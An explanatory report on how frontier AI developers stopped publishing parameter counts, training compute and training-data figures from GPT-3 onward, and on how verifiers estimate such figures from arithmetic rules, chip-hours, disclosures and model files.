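# The decline in published parameter counts, training compute and training data for frontier AI models

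## Parameters, training compute and training data: what the figures mean and how verifiers use them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Three figures describe the scale of this work. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. Developers count training data in tokens, which are pieces of text, often part of a word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

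In 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count, training compute and amount of training data in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). As of 2026, developers of the leading closed models, which outsiders can use only through a product or a programming interface, publish none of these figures. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still publish some. The change matters most to verifiers, which are bodies outside the developer that check claims about what it trained and how. A verifier could be a regulator, a research group, or another government under a future treaty.

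### Why some models have two sizes

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameter count includes every parameter in the file, while its active parameter count includes only those used to process a single token.

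A model's total and active parameter counts can differ widely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists 1.02 trillion total parameters and 42 billion active ones for its larger model, which uses 8 of 384 experts for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, but the active count matters for compute because it determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

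Outsiders usually don't know whether a closed model is dense or a mixture of experts. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tries to estimate minimum sizes for 21 closed models, and has to treat each as a possible mixture of experts.

### Where the 6 comes from

The standard rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

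*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared models of very different sizes by estimating training compute, in floating-point operations, as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 can be derived by counting the operations that training performs for one parameter and one token.

In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. Each parameter multiplies an incoming number, and the result is added to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass then works back through the network to find how each parameter should change. It involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's input, a result the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. The other finds how the error depends on the parameter itself. Each takes another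 2 operations per parameter, bringing the total to 6. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, gives the same derivation for a single layer.

For a dense model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Estimating the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model requires the number of active parameters, not the total. Xiaomi's larger model has 42 billion active parameters, and the company pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens. These figures give about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who had only the total parameter count would get 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 24 times too high.

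The rule is also an approximation because it leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because their texts were short. It stays small when the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that carries each token through the network) is much larger than a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Leaving it out still works for most pretraining. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

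The approximation is less reliable for later stages of training. Xiaomi's larger model has a width of 6,144, and twelve times that is about 74,000 tokens, but its reinforcement learning used sequences of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Most of the model's layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, which limits the extra compute, but an outsider who didn't know this couldn't estimate the correction.

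### The second route: counting chips

There is another way to reach the same number, with no need to know anything about the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Estimation* gives a typical figure of 30–50% for large training runs. It is the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models.

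Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it delivers about 4 × 10^14. At that rate, the 6 × 10^22 FLOP needed to train the 10-billion-parameter model above would take about 42,000 chip-hours, or a little under two days on 1,000 chips.

Suppose the developer also says that it used 1,000 H100s for ten days. At 40% utilisation that would be about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly six times what the parameters and tokens imply. The model may have seen more data than the developer stated, the chips may have spent most of the ten days on another job, or utilisation may have been only 7%. The verifier can't tell which from the arithmetic alone, but can ask the developer to explain this specific discrepancy.

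Erben and colleagues compared the two routes on 23 models with enough published detail to try both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that regulators require both estimates, and suggest treating a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is loose enough that a developer could understate its compute fivefold and still pass.

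Erben and colleagues concede that the comparison doesn't detect fraud, which is a more serious weakness. A developer that invents a token count can just as easily invent a matching number of chip-hours. The two formulas are independent only if their inputs come from different parties, which is why Erben and colleagues also discuss cloud companies' records and electricity use as sources for the hardware figures.

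Hardware-based measurement has an advantage for developers because others can infer little about the training recipe from total compute. A figure of 6 × 10^22 FLOP is equally consistent with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens or 5 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation partly because developers may regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets.

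### What the rule leaves out

Six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens estimates the compute used to pass a known quantity of data through the final model. "Training compute" usually refers only to this. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it as the operations needed to train the final version of the system.

AI developers spend most of their research and development compute budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on such compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models generate), unreleased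 models and other research. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Developers can reasonably leave some of this compute out of the total. Erben and colleagues would exclude discarded runs because, although the developer learns from them, they don't directly contribute to the final model's parameters. Synthetic data generation is harder to classify. They would exclude it by the same logic, since a dataset can serve many models, but they note that the EU's AI Act names it among the activities that count. Two honest developers could therefore publish quite different totals for the same work, so a verifier can't make much use of a compute figure without knowing which counting rule the developer used.

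A similar problem arises when a model is built on an existing one. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers started with an open-weight model and added their own training stages. Applying the rule only to the new tokens would leave out the original pretraining, which Epoch AI's database includes.

Reinforcement learning is the omission that has grown most. Developers train models in two broad phases, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls pre-training, where the model takes in massive amounts of diverse data, and post-training, which refines the model. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts a task, a test or another model grades the attempts, and the training step makes the better ones more likely. The factor of 6 describes only the training step. Generating an attempt takes forward passes, and so does grading when a model does it.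 In Xiaomi's run, the training step accounted for 43.5% of the cost of reinforcement learning, generating attempts for 43.8%, and grading for 12.7%.

None of this mattered when post-training used very little compute. Erben and colleagues make what they call an educated guess that supervised fine-tuning, one stage of Llama 3.1 405B's post-training, took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite a post-training share of about 20%. The share may well keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which the best fraction of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are very small by current standards, so the upward trend is more informative than the exact percentages.

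### How a figure reaches a verifier

Public disclosure means that the developer publishes the figure for anyone to read. Xiaomi, for example, published its parameter and token counts, so anyone can do the calculations above without asking permission.

Under confidential reporting, the developer gives the figure to a regulator or another authorised body, which doesn't publish it. The AI Act works partly this way. A regulator may then know a good deal about a model while independent researchers know nothing, and they can't check the regulator's work.

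The remaining method is outside inference, where someone estimates the figure from whatever evidence is available, such as benchmark scores, prices, chip purchases or leaks. These estimates vary widely in quality. Epoch AI grades the entries in its *Data on AI Models* as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, and its estimate for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reporting. Often there isn't enough evidence. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) identified 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 that might have passed that mark but lacked confirmed training details. They urged developers to report their compute.

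An inferred figure can be good evidence, but it can't stand in for a disclosure, because it commits the developer to nothing.

### A claim to test, and a known answer

Verifiers have two quite different uses for a published figure.

A verifier can treat a published figure as a claim and test whether it is true. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists the claims about a training run that special hardware might one day confirm, namely its compute, quantity of data, parameter count and amount of reinforcement learning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) bases an inspection scheme on compute accounting. The inspected party must show that permitted activities account for all of its large-scale computing, and the verifier looks for any left unexplained. Both approaches need a declared number. If a developer never stated how much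 compute it used to train its model, a verifier who learns that a data centre performed 8 × 10^25 FLOP has nothing to compare that figure with.

Verifiers also use published figures to calibrate forensic methods, which infer facts about a model's training from its weights, outputs or other traces, without trusting the developer's word. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from how much factual knowledge its answers reveal. It fits a curve to 93 open-weight models of known size, then uses the curve to estimate the sizes of closed models, with a 90% error band of about a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI similarly estimates training compute from benchmark scores, using a set of models whose compute it knows.

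Estimation methods are calibrated on models with known figures, which limits their accuracy to what those models can support. If closed developers publish nothing, the calibration set consists almost entirely of open-weight models, and outsiders cannot check whether the fitted curve still holds for closed ones. The published figures also have to be true. Anyone can check an open-weight model's size by downloading the file and counting the parameters, but the file doesn't record how many tokens or operations were used in training, so calibration for data and compute relies partly on the developer's word.

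If a model's published size was used to fit the curve, the curve's agreement with that size is weak evidence that the size is true. A verifier therefore has to leave some disclosed models out of the fit, which requires enough disclosed models for both fitting and testing.

### Thresholds in FLOP

Training compute also affects a developer's legal duties. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties, and some other rules set the threshold at 10^26. Lawmakers chose compute for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders may be able to check it, and it rises with spending, so the burden falls mostly on rich companies.

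A rough estimate of training compute may not show whether a model is above or below a threshold. If the best outside estimate for a closed model is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, the true figure could be on either side of both thresholds.

Published figures narrow the estimate of a model's training compute considerably, but they don't always show whether it exceeds a threshold. Pretraining Xiaomi's larger model took about three quarters of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The company put the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million. That would buy about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chips at the lowest rental price and highest utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for such work, which would keep the total below the threshold. However, Xiaomi also ran a stage it calls mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. If that stage used more than about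 5 trillion tokens, the model exceeds the threshold.

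## OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: what their model reports stopped stating

Xiaomi published enough for an outsider to estimate the compute used in all but one stage of its model's training. OpenAI and Google once published enough for an estimate at least as complete for their largest language models, and Anthropic came close with the research models it built before Claude. All three had stopped publishing this much by the end of 2023. They stopped in different ways, and some of what they still publish is more useful to a verifier than the rest.

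### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper gives 175 billion parameters, 300 billion training tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, along with the number of layers (96), the width (12,288), the batch size and the learning rate. According to an appendix, OpenAI calculated the compute figure by multiplying a more exact parameter count, 174.6 billion, by 300 billion tokens and by 6. The figure matches the rule of thumb because OpenAI used that rule to calculate it, so the match is not independent confirmation.

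OpenAI said that it trained GPT-3 on Nvidia V100 chips in part of a cluster provided by Microsoft, but did not state how many chips it used or for how many hours. Outsiders could estimate the training compute from the model's parameter count and number of training tokens, but even in 2020 they could not check that estimate against hardware figures.

The paper gives more detail about data. OpenAI's dataset contained 410 billion tokens from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; 19 billion from WebText2, a collection of pages OpenAI found by following links; 12 billion and 55 billion from two collections of books; and 3 billion from English Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often, so Common Crawl made up 82% of the dataset but only 60% of the text used in training.

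OpenAI also listed how many times the model passed through each source, which lets readers catch an error. WebText2 has a weight of 22%, and 22% of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, or about 3.5 passes through 19 billion tokens, but the table lists 2.9. Rounding can't explain the gap, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The error is harmless, but nobody could have found it if OpenAI had published only the total. OpenAI gave less detail about the book collections, which it called Books1 and Books2 and described only as coming from the internet, so readers know how much text they supplied but not which books they included.

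The same appendix contains compute totals for BERT, RoBERTa and T5, earlier models from Google and Facebook. OpenAI could calculate these because its competitors had published the inputs. Only half of T5's parameters handle any given token, so its calculation uses 3 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. The total for the largest T5 model is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's.

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, and customers paid to use the model through a programming interface, much as they do with OpenAI's models now. Selling access to a closed model didn't in itself prevent disclosure.

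The decline began before GPT-4. OpenAI never wrote a main technical paper for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documents for the whole series. It found the information on GPT-3.5 scattered across alignment research, product announcements and model pages, and judged the model less transparent to researchers than GPT-3.

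In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the omission explicit, saying it would give no further details of the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar". It explained why in part of one sentence, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI didn't say which reason applied to which item, so readers can't tell whether it withheld the parameter count for safety or only for competitive reasons.

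The GPT-4 Technical Report describes the model's design and training only in very general terms. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard kind of neural network for language. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using publicly available and licensed data, and then fine-tuned it with human feedback.

The report gives 34 rows of exam results, including three levels of sommelier exam, and a few facts about the training data. OpenAI deliberately included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and accidentally included portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Both facts affect how far a reader should trust the test scores, which is presumably why OpenAI reported them.

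One part of the report comes close to revealing the training compute. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. It measured loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where L is the loss, C is training compute and c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. On the chart, OpenAI expressed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers can check the shape of the curve but can't recover a single quantity of FLOP from it. If anyone learned the absolute compute of just one of the smaller models, they could read GPT-4's off the same chart.

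OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. Instead of publishing the figures, OpenAI promised confidential access to parties it would choose.

### OpenAI's system cards, and one exception

For later models, OpenAI moved most of its documentation into system cards, which focus on safety tests. In the GPT-4o card of August 2024, it said the training data ran to October 2023, described broad types of data and named one partner, the picture agency Shutterstock. It didn't give a parameter count, a token count or a compute total. The card for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, also omits these figures.

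OpenAI continued to describe training compute in relative terms. When it announced o1 in September 2024, it showed test accuracy rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, on a logarithmic axis with no numbers. When it released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased training compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude. A verifier could in principle multiply such ratios together, but couldn't calculate an absolute amount of compute without a starting figure.

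OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that selects which of them answers. (This router directs a user's whole request to a model, unlike the one inside a mixture of experts, which directs tokens.) This made a single figure harder to interpret, because a parameter count for "GPT-5" would have to specify which part it covered. Afridi and colleagues note that the model and the product around it are no longer easy to separate.

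The numbers that OpenAI does publish are mostly for customers. Its page for GPT-4.1 gives the maximum text length as 1,047,576 tokens. For GPT-5.4, released in 2026, it lists a limit of around a million tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Customers need these figures to build products, but the figures have little to do with how OpenAI trained the models. Afridi and colleagues found that, across the series, the technical detail available to researchers shrank as the models' practical uses expanded.

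The exception was the model card for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on August 5, 2025, two days before GPT-5. The card lists 116.8 billion total parameters for the larger model, with 5.1 billion active, and 20.9 billion for the smaller, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI also stated that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and that the smaller took almost ten times fewer.

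Publishing the chip-hours revealed more than publishing the parameter count, which anyone could have worked out from the downloaded files. At 40% utilisation, 2.1 million H100-hours is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25.

OpenAI said only that the training data contained "trillions of tokens". Dividing the training compute of 3 × 10^24 by 6 and by 5.1 billion active parameters gives about 100 trillion tokens, a surprisingly large figure that is more than three times what Xiaomi reported for pretraining. The most likely explanation is that utilisation was well below 40%, since models that use so few of their parameters for each token often run inefficiently. The hours may also include reinforcement learning, or the dataset may really have been very large, and one more published number would resolve most of this uncertainty.

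The gpt-oss card shows at least that OpenAI still has such figures ready to publish and can do so when it chooses.

### Google

Google's fullest disclosure came in April 2022 with PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports 780 billion training tokens and breaks them down by source: half came from social media conversations, 27% from web pages, 13% from books, and the rest from code, Wikipedia and news. Multiplying parameters by tokens by 6, the rule of thumb for training compute, gives an estimate of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

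Google also published hardware figures for PaLM, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-3. It trained the model for 1,200 hours on 6,144 of its TPU v4 chips and for another 336 hours on half as many. At the reported utilisation of 46.2% and the chip's peak speed of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that makes about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, one and a half times the other estimate. This estimate is higher because the hours include downtime and some repeated training steps, according to Chowdhery and colleagues.

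At that time, Google researchers also compiled such figures for others to use. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a paper they led, lists parameters, tokens and FLOP for 29 models in four series, ranging from 2.1 million to 280 billion parameters. It separately reports 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, roughly eight times GPT-3's compute.

Two models in the table, Gopher and Chinchilla, help explain why the figures became sensitive. Both came from DeepMind, Google's sister company at the time. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion. Their training compute was almost the same, at 5.5 × 10^23 and 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but Chinchilla was the better model. DeepMind had learned that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and anyone who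 compared the two models' parameter and token counts could learn the same thing.

It also meant that outsiders could no longer infer much about a model's training compute from its parameter count alone.

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4, Google released PaLM 2 and withheld its size and architectural details. Google did state in the technical report that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM, but took more compute to train and used significantly more data. These comparisons are more useful than GPT-4's chart because Google had published PaLM's figures. They imply that the largest PaLM 2 model has fewer than 540 billion parameters and took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. CNBC soon reported, from internal documents, that the model had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would then have taken about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP,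 so CNBC's figures are consistent with both bounds.

An old disclosure remains informative about newer models as long as the developer compares them with the model it describes. Once the developer stops making comparisons, or compares new models only with others whose details are undisclosed, the old figure no longer helps.

When Google released Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, it published parameter counts only for the two versions of Gemini Nano, the smallest model, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Nano runs on phones, where the parameter count largely determines whether a model fits in memory, so Google had a practical reason to publish it. Google did not publish counts for Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, which ran in its data centres.

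Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until several weeks later, in mid-April, and the card was short. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking an international commitment on transparency. Their complaint was about safety testing. The card also omitted the training figures, so publishing it on time would not have disclosed them.

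In a longer technical report that summer, Google disclosed that it had trained the Gemini 2.5 models on several pods of its TPU v5p chips, each with 8,960 chips, spread over multiple data centres. At 40% utilisation, one pod performs about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day and would need about 70 days to reach the European threshold. To estimate Gemini 2.5 Pro's training compute from that rate, an outsider would also need to know how many pods Google used and for how long, neither of which Google published.

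Google stated in the same report that the models are sparse mixtures of experts, and repeated this in the Gemini 3 Pro model card in November 2025. A verifier can infer from this that the total and active parameter counts differ, but not what either count is. The Gemini 3 Pro card describes the types of training data but gives no token count or compute total.

### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. At first, Anthropic also published its model sizes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes models with up to 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had pretrained on 400 billion tokens, more than half of them from filtered Common Crawl. At the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training the largest took about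 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat less than half of GPT-3's training compute. A 2022 Anthropic paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant used the same range of sizes.

These were research models, and Anthropic published their figures before it had a product. It has never published the same figures for Claude, its commercial product. Its record differs a little from those of OpenAI and Google, which stopped publishing figures for product lines that used to have them.

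In the Claude 3 model card of March 2024, Anthropic described its training data as public web pages up to August 2023, non-public data from third parties, data from paid contractors and data it had generated itself. It also named its cloud hardware providers, Amazon and Google, and its programming frameworks. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, is far longer, at more than a hundred pages, and deals mostly with tests of the models' behaviour. Its account of training is still a short description of data sources, with no parameter, token or compute totals.

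Anthropic once disclosed an upper limit on a model's training compute. In February 2025, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet belonged to a new generation of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic contacted him to say that it didn't, and that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Mollick added the correction to his newsletter.

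Elon Musk's xAI has relied even more on informal statements. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and gave its size as 314 billion parameters, but the figures for later models have come largely from Musk. He said Grok 3 used about ten times as much training compute as Grok 2. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

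Musk's remark is stronger evidence than a leak because he made it publicly and had access to the facts, but it is weaker than a statement in a technical report because he didn't define the figure. He presumably meant total parameters. Nobody can calculate training compute from the 3 trillion figure without also knowing the number of active parameters and training tokens.

### The record from 2020 to 2026

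In the table, "partly stated" means that the company gave a figure for only some versions, a comparison with a model whose figures are public, or another number that narrows the possible range. General descriptions of data sources without quantities count as withheld, as do ratios to a model whose figures are undisclosed.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
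| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Stated: 175 billion | Stated: 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Stated: 300 billion tokens, with mixture |
| Anthropic's largest early research model | December 2021 | Stated: 52 billion | Partly stated: follows from size and tokens | Stated: 400 billion tokens |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Stated: 540 billion | Stated: 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Stated: 780 billion tokens, with mixture |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
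| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Partly stated: fewer than PaLM | Partly stated: more than PaLM | Partly stated: more than PaLM |
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Partly stated: Nano versions only | Withheld | Withheld |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| o1 | September 2024 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
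| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Partly stated: 3 trillion, in a talk | Withheld | Withheld |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Stated: 116.8 billion, 5.1 billion active | Partly stated: 2.1 million H100-hours | Partly stated: "trillions of tokens" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
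| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

### The 2026 reports on research pace

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to publish a different kind of information. Both were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and both argued that the public should be able to follow it. Some of the new figures concern compute, so they might fill the gaps in the table.

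Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made an early case for publishing internal evidence. It described, for example, how AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published research in a test called CORE-Bench to nearly all of it in fifteen months. It argued that only evidence from inside the companies, not public tests, can reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development.

OpenAI followed with much more detail in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at OpenAI's list prices. The organisation was getting 3.1 working days from AI agents for every working day of human labour. Fortune (2026) called *Research acceleration* an "unusually granular picture" of how research is being automated inside a leading company, which seems fair.

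The compute figures are also detailed, but they're all relative. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its newest model, might have critical hacking capabilities, so it restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

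It's possible to get something out of these percentages that OpenAI didn't state. If A is the original allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to everything else, then

0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore had roughly a quarter of the chips in this group of workloads before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards. No amount of algebra will give the number of chips, however, because multiplying both A and B by a thousand leaves every percentage the same. OpenAI's text gives no total of chips or FLOP for Astra or any other model. It notes that the company's available compute has "grown significantly since 2025", without a figure, and that future reports will have to balance openness against protecting proprietary information.

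Anthropic's version, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, came eleven days later. It proposed measuring three things: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic included the third because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, a striking reason given the table above. Wheatley quoted that passage in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

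Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The published figures are shares of total research and development compute, so only someone who also has that total can verify them.

Company-wide spending gives a very rough total. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $770 million a week. If all of that had gone to research and development, safety work's 6% share would be $46 million. Safety work in that week in July probably cost less, possibly much less, because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers. Neither figure shows how much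 went into training a particular Claude model.

OpenAI's company-wide computing total is also too large to show whether any one model is above or below a legal threshold. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had reached about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of that year. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about five hours.

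Some outsiders get to see more. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor such metrics, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has already carried out an assessment with unusually broad access and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

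Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removed material as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which is similar to one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding details of GPT-4, competition. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. But they have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way.

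Loss is the closest thing to a technical figure that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for each generation of models. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the trend in pretraining loss for the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic published its own curve in reply on December 4. Kaplan (2026) presented the two curves side by side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that AI companies rarely share such data. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026), the companies still disagree about the unit of measurement and the level at which to slow down.

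Loss measures how well the finished pretrained model predicts text, and lower is better. As Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out the part of training that has grown most. It also doesn't show how much compute went into pretraining. OpenAI's curve from the GPT-4 report relates loss to compute, but an outsider would need the constants a, b and c to calculate compute from loss. These depend on the training data, the text used to measure loss and the developer's methods, and they change as the methods improve.

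The GPT-3 paper plotted loss against training compute in absolute units, while the GPT-4 report gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The 2026 charts for both companies plot loss against time, so readers can see that the models keep improving but can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better data or methods.

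## Llama, DeepSeek and other open-weight models: known size, shrinking detail on data and compute

A developer that releases a model's weights can't keep its size secret, because anyone can count the parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts them for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Each expert consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 grids of numbers, which together hold 44 million parameters. A typical layer has 11.3 billion parameters in its 257 experts and about 0.2 billion in its attention and router. The model has 58 such layers, three simpler ones, and two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The total is 671 billion parameters, which matches the figure DeepSeek published.

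The active parameter count can be calculated from the same files. The router sends each token to eight experts, and a ninth expert handles every token. These nine experts and the rest of their layer have about 585 million parameters, and the active total for the whole model is about 37 billion. DeepSeek had to publish the number of experts per token because nobody can run the model properly without it.

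Published counts for a model can still differ depending on what they include, though anyone with the model's files can settle the question. The software developer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, put the same model at 685 billion parameters, which includes an extra module for predicting more than one token ahead. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a newer model, gives 552 billion "backbone" parameters in its abstract and only later mentions another 196 billion in a memory component called Engram.

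The files reveal much less about a model's training than about its size. Training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so a model's file is the same size after one trillion tokens as after fifteen trillion. The file also doesn't list the websites the training data came from or the chips used, although a verifier may be able to infer something about these from the weights.

### Llama

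Meta gave its fullest account of training data in February 2023, with the first Llama. According to *What Carries Forward?*, an audit of open models' documentation (Islam and Zaman, 2026), Meta took 67% of the text from Common Crawl and 15% from C4, a cleaned-up set of Common Crawl pages. GitHub, Wikipedia and books supplied 4.5% each, a repository of scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Within two months, a group led by the company Together had used these details to build RedPajama, an open imitation of the dataset.

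Five months later, Meta described the data for Llama 2 only as a new mix of publicly available sources, though it added a breakdown by language.

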